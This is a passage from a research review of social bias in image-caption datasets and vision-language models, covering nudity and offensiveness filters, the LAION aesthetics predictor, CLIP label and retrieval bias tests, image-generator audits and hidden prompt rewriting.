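Nudity in art is even harder to classify, because a museum's painting and a pornographic picture can show the same body. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes. They couldn't reliably distinguish these from pornography using the image alone, even after further training on the task, and their errors varied with gender and artistic style. The researchers propose a method that also uses text. This makes sense because a caption such as "oil on canvas, 1863" may identify an image as art when the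 pixels don't, though a pornographic site could also label its pictures as art.

No one seems to have run a comparable test of image classifiers on queer content. The flagged images of gender-nonconforming men are suggestive, but Leu and colleagues don't say how many there were. Text gives firmer grounds for concern. Díaz and colleagues found that many LAION-400M captions with queer identity terms are sexual, so removing sexual material could also remove a large part of the captions that use a given term.

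The same audits provide less evidence about what the classifiers miss. Leu and colleagues didn't measure this, because there was no reliable labelled set of explicit images and downloading and keeping such images raises ethical problems. A classifier with few false alarms may let more pornography through, so the table above isn't enough to determine which of the three is best.

Hong and colleagues took about 400,000 CommonPool pairs that had passed DataComp's own safety filter and looked up their source websites in a directory run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare classed the sites behind 4,104 of these pairs as not safe for work. The researchers read the captions of those pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit, including one that threatened rape. At this rate, the full 12.8 billion pairs would include almost 7 million explicit captions. The true number is probably higher,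 because the researchers read only English text and only captions from sites that Cloudflare had flagged.

Eleven of the 211 explicit captions (about 5%) passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of captions in general. The filter removed most of the explicit captions even though it isn't designed to, but it would still leave about 350,000 explicit captions in the full dataset.

### Illegal images

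The strongest argument for safety filters is that some images must not be in a dataset. Photographs of child sexual abuse are illegal, and many other sexual images are online without the consent of the people in them. Nobody can check billions of images by hand, and looking at such material harms reviewers. Leu and colleagues say they consider filters necessary.

LAION's experience shows that an automatic filter can be necessary and still inadequate. Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP vectors to remove illegal content and warned that harmful images would probably still get through. According to Hong and colleagues, LAION's classifier had failed to tag some of the abuse images that led to LAION-5B's removal.

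Other methods depend less on what a classifier has learned about women's faces. Dataset builders can check their files against the digital fingerprints of known abuse images that child-protection organisations keep, though this can't find images that nobody has reported yet. Builders could also drop every site that Cloudflare classes as unsafe, which would remove about 1% of CommonPool and wouldn't require downloading any images. Hong and colleagues recommend combining several such measures, and suggest as an alternative starting with sources that builders know to be safe and adding to them.

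### A sense of the offensive learned from captions

Most of these filters look for sexual content. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) presents Q16, a tool meant to find offensive images of any kind. Q16 is named after a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether anything in the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. LAION later used Q16 to tag LAION-5B.

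The researchers suspected that CLIP had already learned what people find offensive from the captions in its training data. To test this, they used photographs that people had rated from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). They treated the 962 with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 with an average above 3.5 as counterexamples. Before any training on the ratings, they plotted CLIP's vectors for these images and found that the two groups separated along one of the main directions of variation.

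They then asked CLIP to choose between pairs of sentences, such as "This image is about something positive" and the same sentence with "negative". This worked about as well as a network that had learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and then trained on all the moral ratings. In the final version, they replaced the two sentences with two vectors, z<sub>ok</sub> and z<sub>bad</sub>, and adjusted only these to fit the ratings. The program flags an image with vector v if

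$$\cos(v, z_{\text{bad}}) > \cos(v, z_{\text{ok}})$$

CLIP itself doesn't change. Accuracy rose above 90% with only 60 rated images and reached 96.3% with the full training set of about 1,500. Networks pretrained on ImageNet reached 78% to 85%. Part of CLIP's advantage came from a better architecture, but a CLIP model with the same architecture as the ImageNet networks still reached 90.6%.

This is good evidence that a model trained on captions contains something like a notion of appropriateness, since 60 examples would hardly be enough to teach one from nothing. It's weaker evidence that the captions' wording is responsible, because OpenAI's data was also larger and more varied than ImageNet, which mostly shows animals and objects and would teach a network little about violence or humiliation. The test was easier than real use because the researchers left out the 1,267 images with middling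 ratings. Of the word pairs they tried, "positive" and "negative" worked best, ahead of "moral" and "immoral", so CLIP may have learned which pictures are unpleasant more than which ones show something wrong.

The images Q16 flagged support that reading. It picked out 40,501 ImageNet pictures, or 3%. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. It also flagged 554 ticks and 397 spiders, though few people would call a photograph of a spider immoral. But it also found swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms and injured women that an earlier search by hand had missed. In OpenImages, Google's collection of labelled photographs, it found a picture of American soldiers posing with corpses at the Abu Ghraib prison. Human annotators had drawn boxes on it and labelled it "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face".

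### Whose ratings tuned it

The moral ratings come from *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, which Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) built for psychology experiments. They paid 476 online workers, about 90% of them in the United States and the rest in India, to find pictures of concepts such as cruelty, loyalty and theft. The raters were 1,812 online workers in the United States and 904 psychology students at the University of Melbourne. The students' average age was 19, and 24% were men.

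Crone and colleagues took care to balance their raters politically. Each image had ratings on each scale from at least five American liberals, five conservatives, five people who were neither, and five of the students. They made no similar effort to include raters from other countries, who might rate a picture of someone drinking alcohol, eating beef or burning a flag quite differently.

The raters also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means the image alone determines the rating, the reliability of a single person's moral rating was only fair, between 0.4 and 0.6. Averages over about 35 people were much more stable, and Q16 was trained on those averages, so it treats an image that split the raters the same as one that nearly everyone condemned if both averages fall below the cutoff.

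Schramowski and colleagues say that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of these 2,716 people, in addition to whatever CLIP had absorbed. They advise having people review the flagged images for each use instead of deleting them automatically. LAION's decision to tag images instead of deleting them is consistent with this advice. A developer who wants a program to recognise dangerous animals needs the spider images, and anyone who wants a model to recognise a swastika needs images of swastikas.

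### Eighteen volunteers and a photography contest

An attractive picture isn't safer or better described than an ugly one, but developers of image generators filter for beauty as well. LAION's aesthetics predictor, which selected training images for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, takes an image's CLIP vector and estimates how highly people would rate the picture from 1 to 10. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind it to three sources:

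| Source | Images | Who rated them | Typical ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (2012) | 255,530 photographs | Members of dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest site | About 200 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (2022) | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos (2022) | 26,730 web images | 18 LAION volunteers | 1 |

The 50 most active of the 294 enthusiasts gave 87% of the ratings in that set, so it reflects a narrower range of opinion than the number of raters suggests. According to the set's documentation, the raters were probably mostly Americans and Europeans with a taste for science, fantasy and the "nerdy". Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone. He said in a video that he gave the three sources equal weight because the results suited his "subjective taste". He also asked others to improve on the predictor,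 but as of January 2026 LAION hadn't released a successor.

Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of the roughly 1.2 billion images that the predictor scored at 4.5 or more with the captions of the 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Captions with "woman" or "women" were more likely to be in the top group than captions with any other identity term they tested. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people were less common there than chance would predict. The top group had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian" and none with "non-binary". Terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also overrepresented, while terms for Jews and Muslims were underrepresented.

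Taylor and colleagues interpret the result for women as a male gaze, in which pictures of women exist to please a male viewer. This is plausible given who built the predictor, but the captions alone can't establish it, because "Portrait of a woman" is a common title for a painting and the predictor gives high scores to painted portraits. Some other terms are even less reliable. "White" appears in 9,617 of the top captions, and if LAION is like CommonPool, most of these describe clothes and other objects.

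Artworks with museum records show more clearly which images the predictor scores highly. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs, mostly realistic landscapes and portraits. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

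The researchers call this an imperial gaze because they think the predictor's scores reflect white, Western tastes. A preference for European art is at best part of the cause, since Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, 4.29, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. The predictor seems to give photographs of objects low scores wherever the objects come from. A preference for flat, realistic pictures would still exclude most African and Islamic art from a dataset, so the effect is much the same.

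The same preference appears when only paintings are scored. In WikiArt, an online collection of mostly Western art, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high.

Developers need to keep a generator from learning mainly from logos, slides and product thumbnails, and people who ask for a picture usually want a nice one. The predictor helps with this, because shops and stock agencies supply many of the images that score above 4.5, while sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work are much more prominent above 6.5. But it's a poor guide to whether an unusual picture is good. Contest voters on dpchallenge.com judged each photograph against a theme, and photographs on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so the predictor may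 have learned to give grim subjects lower scores too. AVA also includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, because the ones that divided voters were often unconventional, but LAION trained its predictor only on the averages.

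## How CLIP-type models classify and retrieve people

An audit of captions shows which words accompany which people, but a model trained on them may not learn all of these associations. CLIP-type models are the easiest to test because they can compare any phrase with any photograph without further training. Researchers have run such tests since 2021, mostly with standard sets of face photographs. Many of their results depend heavily on the phrases and photographs they chose.

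### How the tests work

In zero-shot classification, a researcher writes a list of labels, such as "a photo of a criminal", and the model gives each photograph the label whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. In a retrieval test, the researcher enters one phrase, has the model rank all the photographs by similarity to it, and counts who appears at the top.

Other tests compare average similarities between groups. Hamidieh and colleagues score how closely a phrase c is tied to a group G as

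$$d(c,G) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in G}\, s(c,x) - \text{mean}_{x \notin G}\, s(c,x)}{\text{sd}_{x}\, s(c,x)}$$

where s(c,x) is the similarity between the phrase and photograph x, and sd is the standard deviation over all photographs. Psychologists usually call a score of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Most of the photographs come from two collections. FairFace has 108,501 faces from Flickr, labeled by crowdworkers and split roughly equally among seven racial groups. In the Chicago Face Database, all 597 volunteers face the camera in the same grey T-shirt against a white background.

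### OpenAI's test of insulting labels

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's model classify 10,000 FairFace photographs. Fourteen of the labels combined a race with a gender. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

| Perceived group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
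|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave the non-human labels, which repeat an old racist insult, to Black people nearly twice as often as to any other group. It gave the crime labels to White people more often than to Black people, contrary to the familiar stereotype.

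Children and teenagers received insulting labels especially often. Among people aged 10 to 19, 29.5% got a crime-related or non-human label. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list of possible labels and ran the same model on the same photographs, the rate fell to 14.7%, while the rate for people in their thirties hardly changed (13.9% to 13.4%).

One extra label can greatly change the result of zero-shot classification. To turn similarities into probabilities, the program typically multiplies them by 100 and takes exponentials, as in contrastive training. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.22 with "a photo of a criminal", 0.21 with "a photo of a human being" and 0.20 with "a photo of a suspicious person". The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the researcher adds "a photo of a man in a T-shirt", with a similarity of 0.27, the probability of "criminal" drops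 below 1%. Because the classifier always picks from the list it is given, a high rate of insulting labels may just mean that no label on the list described the picture well.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested photographs of members of the US Congress and recorded every label above a minimum probability. With a minimum of 4%, the most probable occupations for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the minimum to 0.5% added "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A user shown only the top label would not see these associations, but someone searching a large archive for "housekeeper" might.

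### Who is just a person

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, added the neutral label that OpenAI's list lacked. They had CLIP label 86,744 FairFace photographs with either "a photo of a person" or a label that named a race. CLIP assigned the neutral label to 47.9% of White people, 16.8% of Middle Eastern people and at most 5% of every other group. In a separate test with gender labels, it assigned "person" to 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women.

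The gap for age was even wider. CLIP chose "person" over any age label for more than half of people in their thirties and forties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten. It also stopped using the neutral label at a younger age for women than for men. Among people in their fifties, it chose "person" for 47% of men but only 25% of women.

Wolfe and Caliskan liken these results to the way caption writers mention some people's race and gender but not others', though they couldn't check this in OpenAI's unreleased captions. The ambiguity of the word "white" may also contribute. If it mostly describes clothes and walls in captions, "a photo of a White person" will be a poor match for a White face, whatever the model has learned about people.

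Either explanation could account for some of the puzzling crime rates in OpenAI's test. If the label "White man" fits White men poorly and the list has no "person", CLIP is more likely to choose "criminal". East Asian faces rarely got a crime label, perhaps because CLIP matched them so readily to "East Asian". But that can't be the full explanation, because CLIP also readily gave Indian people a racial label, and 24.4% of them still got a crime-related label in the other test.

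*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) found that CLIP tended to give multiracial faces the label of the minority group. This follows the "one-drop rule" that Americans historically used to exclude people from the category White.

### Who counts as American

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, on photographs from the Chicago Face Database. They adapted the tests from psychological experiments in which Americans linked being American with being White. All the volunteers in the database joined it in the United States, so their photographs give little basis for treating any of them as foreign. In the CLIP scores below, a positive score means that the phrase is closer to White faces, and a negative score means that it is closer to the other group's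 faces.

| Phrase | White or Asian | White or Black | White or Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words, as opposed to "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| "someone who is patriotic" | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| "someone who is an immigrant to America" | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| "someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

The paper's title fits the comparisons with Asian and Latino people much better than the one with Black people. CLIP strongly linked Asian and Latino faces with immigration, but the "we" and "they" words didn't separate White from Black faces at all. Captions that mention "races and backgrounds" probably often accompany pictures of people who aren't White, which may explain why the last row looks flattering to Black and Asian people.

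BLIP, which can answer questions about a picture, gave cruder results. Asked "Is this person an American?", it answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. Asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian volunteers. It placed 64% of the Latino volunteers in California, apparently including some it had classed as not American. Its captions never mentioned the race of White people, but mentioned the race of up to 37% of Asian people and up to 18% of Black people, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed.

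CLIP's associations with race can reflect real population figures as well as prejudice about who belongs. Wolfe and Caliskan ranked the faces by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" each US state. The racial mix of the top-ranked faces accounted for 74% of the variation between states in the census, although CLIP overestimated the numbers of Black and Asian people.

### Searching for a "terrorist"

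Hamidieh and colleagues tested a much wider vocabulary. They compiled 374 words about subjects such as crime, wealth, religion and occupation, put each word into a phrase, and retrieved the 100 FairFace photographs closest to that phrase. Most of the photographs retrieved for "terrorist" showed Middle Eastern men.

In one model trained on LAION's 2 billion English image-caption pairs, "terrorist" had a score of 1.05 for people labelled Middle Eastern, far above the highest-scoring crime word for Black people ("felon", 0.37), White people ("psychopath", 0.32) or Latino people ("gang-related", 0.20). Some word has to score highest for each group, so a score of 0.20 is weak evidence of a stereotype. But 1.05 is a large score, and crime words are also unusually common in LAION's captions for people who look Middle Eastern.

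Retrieval lists show what a user of a search tool would see, but they exaggerate the average differences between groups. Suppose seven equal-sized groups have bell-shaped similarity scores, and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher than the rest. In the top 100 of 86,744 photographs, that group will fill about 30 places, although its proportional share is 14. With a difference of one standard deviation, it will fill about 80.

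Hamidieh and colleagues argue that these associations must come from the model because each FairFace image contains only a face, but the photographs are less uniform than this implies. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) preferred the Chicago photographs partly because FairFace's are "visually noisy". Some of the men that CLIP retrieved for "terrorist" may have been wearing a headdress or a uniform. A model that treated a headdress as a sign of terrorism would still be making a harmful error, but it would not be responding to facial features.

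More than half of the faces retrieved for "homemaker" were Indian women, and those retrieved for "CEO" were mainly White men. A study that measured only gender would have missed the racial skew in both results. Pooling results across search phrases can hide gender skew too, because a phrase that returns too many men can cancel out one that returns too many women. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) criticises an earlier study for this.

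Hamidieh and colleagues compared four models, one of which had been adjusted to reduce gender bias. That model had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias, and it associated Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" even more strongly than OpenAI's original model did. The researchers attribute this to the adjustment. They may be right, but the adjusted model also cuts images into smaller patches than the original they compared it with, so some of the difference could have existed before the adjustment.

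Tests have also found a bias in CLIP-type models that parallels the pornographic captions in web datasets. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that these models reproduce the human tendency, studied by psychologists, to treat women and girls as bodies and disregard their thoughts and feelings.

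### Does more data make it worse?

Because LAION released two English datasets of different sizes, researchers could study whether training on more captions makes a model more prejudiced. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. They used the Chicago photographs and OpenAI's seven insulting labels, but replaced the race and gender labels with a single alternative, "human being".

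With the larger dataset, the probability of the label "criminal" rose in the larger models, by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, and fell in the smaller models, by 20% and 47% respectively. The paper describes these as changes in probability, so they may be percentage points rather than relative changes.

The effects have opposite signs, so more data does not always make models worse. The comparison also covers fewer than 14 independent models, because several are snapshots of the same training run, taken one pass through the data apart. Only three architectures had versions trained on both datasets, and only one of those was large, so the finding for large models comes from a single architecture. Nobody repeated the training to see how much the result varies by chance. One of the small models already labelled nearly every Black man a criminal after training on the smaller dataset,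 so its rate could hardly have risen.

The datasets differed in filtering as well as size, since LAION used a looser CLIP threshold for the larger one. The model file names also suggest that the models trained on LAION-2B-en processed more than twice as many examples in total. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size and the number of training passes probably affected the results.

The paper's abstract reports that non-human labels became less likely with more data, but its results section reports that the scores for these labels were close to zero in every model, so the scores could hardly have dropped. The same paragraph of the results also states that the models chose these labels instead of "human being", which contradicts the near-zero scores.

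Other studies of scale have produced different results, partly because they measure different things. Ghate and colleagues cite a comparison of nine CLIP models in which those trained on larger datasets had the least gender bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) covers 131 models and reports that the choice of dataset and filter predicted bias better than dataset size did. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on more data associated faces with character traits more as people do. This may be expected when a model learns from more human captions, and it doesn't necessarily mean that every prejudice grows.

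### Why so many faces were "criminal"

The large models in the 2024 test labelled 77% of Black faces and 71% of Latino faces "criminal", but also 61% of White faces and 28% of Asian faces. Rates this high suggest that something about the test favoured the label.

One likely reason is that the photographs look a lot like police photographs. They show people in plain clothes against a blank wall, looking straight at the camera with a neutral expression. Web captions for such pictures probably mention crime more often than captions for holiday snapshots do. The alternative label, "human being", was also weak because hardly anyone captions a portrait that way, so CLIP has had little chance to learn that the phrase goes with ordinary faces.

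Neither problem explains the differences between the groups, since all the volunteers posed in the same way and the labels were the same for everyone. But the label list can change the size of those differences, and sometimes their direction. Birhane and colleagues concede that one could "trivially" flip their results by choosing other labels, another sentence template or another architecture, but argue that they made the most standard choices available and still found the problem. This is a fair defence against a charge of cherry-picking, though it doesn't show that the standard choices were good ones.

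### From similarities to search results and chat models

Ghate and colleagues tested whether the associations found by tests of average similarity also appear in what a model retrieves. They measured how close each face was to 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to the same face from a list of about 20,000, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged how positive the words were. They also ran the test from text to images. Across 114 such analyses of two OpenAI CLIP models and BLIP-2, the correlation between the similarity and retrieval measures averaged 0.83.

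A high correlation is unsurprising, because both measures come from the same similarity scores. Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the correlation varied between groups. In one text-to-image test of BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for White women and about 0.5 for Asian and Black men. So the link isn't automatic, but the result is mainly useful because someone who finds bias in a model's similarity scores can expect to see it in search results, unless someone retrains the model in between.

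Associations and search results were generally more strongly correlated in the larger CLIP model than in the smaller one, which Ghate and colleagues describe as greater propagation of bias. A model with very mild associations could also have search results that match them closely, so the higher correlations don't mean that the larger model was more biased.

The link is much less clear after further training. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) took ten CLIP models of similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same small language model, and trained only the connector between them. None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after this training was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61. The paper suggests that training pulls the models towards the language model's representations, so they end up much alike.

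This result is useful evidence against assuming that a chat model inherits every bias of its image encoder. But with ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A correlation also shows only whether the more biased encoders produced the more biased chat models. If all ten encoders passed on the same stereotype to the same degree, the correlation would be zero.

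In the same paper, Ramos and colleagues show that how biased a model appears relative to others depends on the pictures used to test it. They ranked 29 CLIP models by how unevenly they matched captions to pictures of men and women, first on a whole collection and then on clusters of similar pictures. The model that was fourth least biased overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. Only the ranking on watermarked pictures clearly resembled the overall one (a correlation of 0.59). Some clusters may have had little more than 100 images, so part of the disagreement is probably noise.

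Neither of these 2025 studies tested SigLIP 2 or MetaCLIP 2, Meta's multilingual successor to CLIP. Their results may not apply to these newer encoders, because both were trained on different captions, and SigLIP 2 was also trained on tasks that involve no captions.

### Which results hold up across tests

The most consistent finding is that these models associate crime with men more than with women. OpenAI's CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women in FairFace. In the Chicago photographs, the LAION-trained models labelled men "criminal" 45% more often than women of the same race. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests of a LAION-trained model, "terrorist" scored 0.75 for men, while no crime word scored above 0.02 for women. The results agree even though the tests used two collections of photographs, different label lists and models trained on different data. They also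 agree with the counts of crime words in LAION's captions.

Both OpenAI's and LAION's models strongly associate Middle Eastern men with "terrorist", but the evidence comes from one study and one collection of photographs. Researchers who used the Chicago Face Database couldn't check for this association because the database has no Middle Eastern category. There is broader evidence that models treat Asian people as foreign, since CLIP, SLIP and BLIP all linked Asian people with immigration and with "they" words.

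Studies conflict on which specific labels the models attach to Black people. White people got crime labels more often than Black people in OpenAI's test, but less often in the 2024 test. OpenAI's model gave non-human labels to 14.4% of Black people, but the LAION-trained models almost never did. The more general association between Black people and negative words seems more robust. Ghate and colleagues found that Black women and Black men were the groups closest to negative words, with standardised scores of −1.43 and −1.31, compared with about 0.45 for White women and White men. They used a large vocabulary instead of a few insults, so no single label could determine the result, but they used photos of the same Chicago volunteers as the 2024 test.

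None of the percentages transfers to a real product. A photo archive, for example, has holiday pictures and group portraits, and its users probably don't search for "suspicious person". A developer would have to test the model on the pictures and words that people will use, and include neutral labels that fit an ordinary face.

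## What image generators and chat models say and show about people

People usually see the pictures an image generator makes from their request, or the sentences a chat model writes about a photograph, rather than a CLIP-type model's similarity scores. Developers add further training, safety filters and hidden instructions to these systems, so a stereotype in the captions may reach users weakened, strengthened or not at all.

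### The first audits of image generators

In an early audit, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 100 faces for each of ten descriptions and ten occupations. None of the prompts mentioned race or gender. The prompt "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "a thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces.

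To estimate the race and gender of the people pictured in each occupation, the researchers compared each picture's CLIP vector with average vectors for groups in the Chicago Face Database and chose the closest group. This method classified 99% of the software developers as White, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman. The exact percentages are doubtful, because the method allowed only three racial groups and CLIP may respond to a nurse's uniform as well as her face.

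They also asked for pictures of household objects, with and without naming a continent. When they named no continent, 100% of the backyards, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens were closest to the North American pictures. The only other continents in the comparison were Asia and Africa, so a European kitchen would probably have counted as North American.

Prompts that contradicted a stereotype often failed to override it. Most pictures generated for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, and "an African man and his mansion" produced pictures of a simple or broken-down house. OpenAI's DALL·E did better on occupations, where its developers had added measures to vary skin tone and gender. But when asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it produced a picture in which she appeared to be listening to someone else. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose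 striking examples, so these failures show what the systems could produce, but not how often they did.

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) was a larger study, covering more than 96,000 images from DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Because an invented person has no gender or ethnicity to identify, the researchers didn't rely on labels alone. They compared how the images changed when a prompt named a gender or ethnicity with how they changed when it named one of about 150 occupations. The results followed US labour statistics to some extent, but all three systems showed too many White people and men.

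In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) studied how image generators depict transgender, non-binary and other non-cisgender people. They put identity terms into ten prompt templates, five of them adapted from alt-text in Conceptual Captions, and generated images with DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six annotators labelled 984 of the images. They saw actual or implied nudity in 12% of the images for trans identities and 14% of those for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use. Both rates were significantly higher than for prompts that said only "woman" or "man".

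The word "cisgender" also raised the rate, to 8%, perhaps because it contains "gender". That would suggest the association is with the word more than with the people. Other images showed a sign of the identity instead of a person. Of the images for non-binary terms, 28% contained text or symbols, and 18% of those for "queer" contained a flag. These figures pool three models, so they don't show which one was worst.

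### Are newer generators different?

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. They generated 2,000 images with each version, covering 20 occupations and five ways of phrasing the request, and used the face-analysis program DeepFace to label the people.

| Model | Labelled men | Women's share, compared with the US workforce | Labelled White |
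|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27 points | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −28 points | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20 points | 62.0% |

The newest version had the smallest gender gap but generated the most White people. Of the pilots it generated, 98% were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. Even in ten occupations traditionally associated with women, 57.6% of the images from the four models showed men.

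That last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier audit. Bianchi and colleagues got only feminine faces for "a person cleaning", while 80% to 92% of Gupta and Brown's cleaners were men. The earlier prompts asked for faces and most of the later ones asked for people at work, which may have led the models to draw janitors in uniform. Labeling errors could also contribute to the difference, since Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that returns a gender even if the program finds no face, though one of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels. They also generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height that SDXL's developers intended, which may have affected that model's results.

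SDXL is the most male-dominated model in one 2026 audit but fairly balanced by sex in another. The second audit, *BiasIG* (2026), covers eight generators and reports that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but did poorly on racial diversity. The disagreement over SDXL suggests that the prompts and the scoring can matter as much as the model.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that the split between men and women differed significantly from even in more than 110 of 120 combinations of model and profession. With 50 images per combination, a split of 33 to 17 is statistically significant, so the result shows that skews are common but not necessarily extreme. A model that matched the real share of women among nurses would also differ significantly from an even split. In *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), the usual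 bias scores for five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1-dev, agreed only partly with people's ratings of the images.

Occupations are also the prompts developers are most likely to have corrected for. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) instead tests four phrases that mean little more than "a person", using 400 images per phrase from each of two commercial systems in January 2026.

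| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

DeepFace labelled 97% of the people in images from OpenAI's system and 96% of those in images from Google's as White. It labelled none of the 1,600 people in Google's images as Black. The people labelled White still varied in skin tone. Google's system produced darker and more varied skin tones than OpenAI's, although make-up on the many women accounts for part of the difference.

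White people thus remained the default in these two systems, as in 2022, but men did not. OpenAI and Google probably trained on much of the same web data. If so, the opposite results for "a human being" must come largely from how each company selected its data, trained its model or handled the request.

### Hidden changes to the request

Commercial generators often rewrite a user's prompt before generating the image, usually without showing the new version. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Baumann (2026) examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, using 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The rewrites added the fewest cultural markers when the context was the United States. They added many more for non-Western and non-English-speaking contexts, using a narrow vocabulary whatever the topic and often recognisable stereotypes. Caption writers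 have a similar habit of mentioning only what departs from their own default.

Baumann then gave the original and rewritten prompts to image generators that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped images, so some of the stereotyping in these products comes from the rewriting step rather than the image model. One of the three systems, GPT Image 1.5, is also the one that drew men when asked for "a human being".

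An audit of generated images therefore can't show that web captions caused a stereotype. Tests of chat models can't show this either, because the models' answers also depend on the text they learned from, later training and the developer's instructions.

### Refusals and missing associations

Many tests of chat models use questions that directly invite a stereotype, such as whether the person in a photograph is a CEO or a secretary. The model should decline to answer, since a face doesn't show someone's job. But it can decline because it doesn't associate women with secretarial work, or because its developers trained it not to answer such questions. In the second case, the association may still influence its other answers.

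In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) measured how often this problem arises. They drew 300 prompts from each of four existing tests and counted refusals, including answers such as "unsure". Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the test, and GPT-5 refused 49% to 97%. Recent open models, such as InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, also refused often. At a refusal rate of 97%, a model answers only nine of the 300 prompts, which is too few to compare groups of people.

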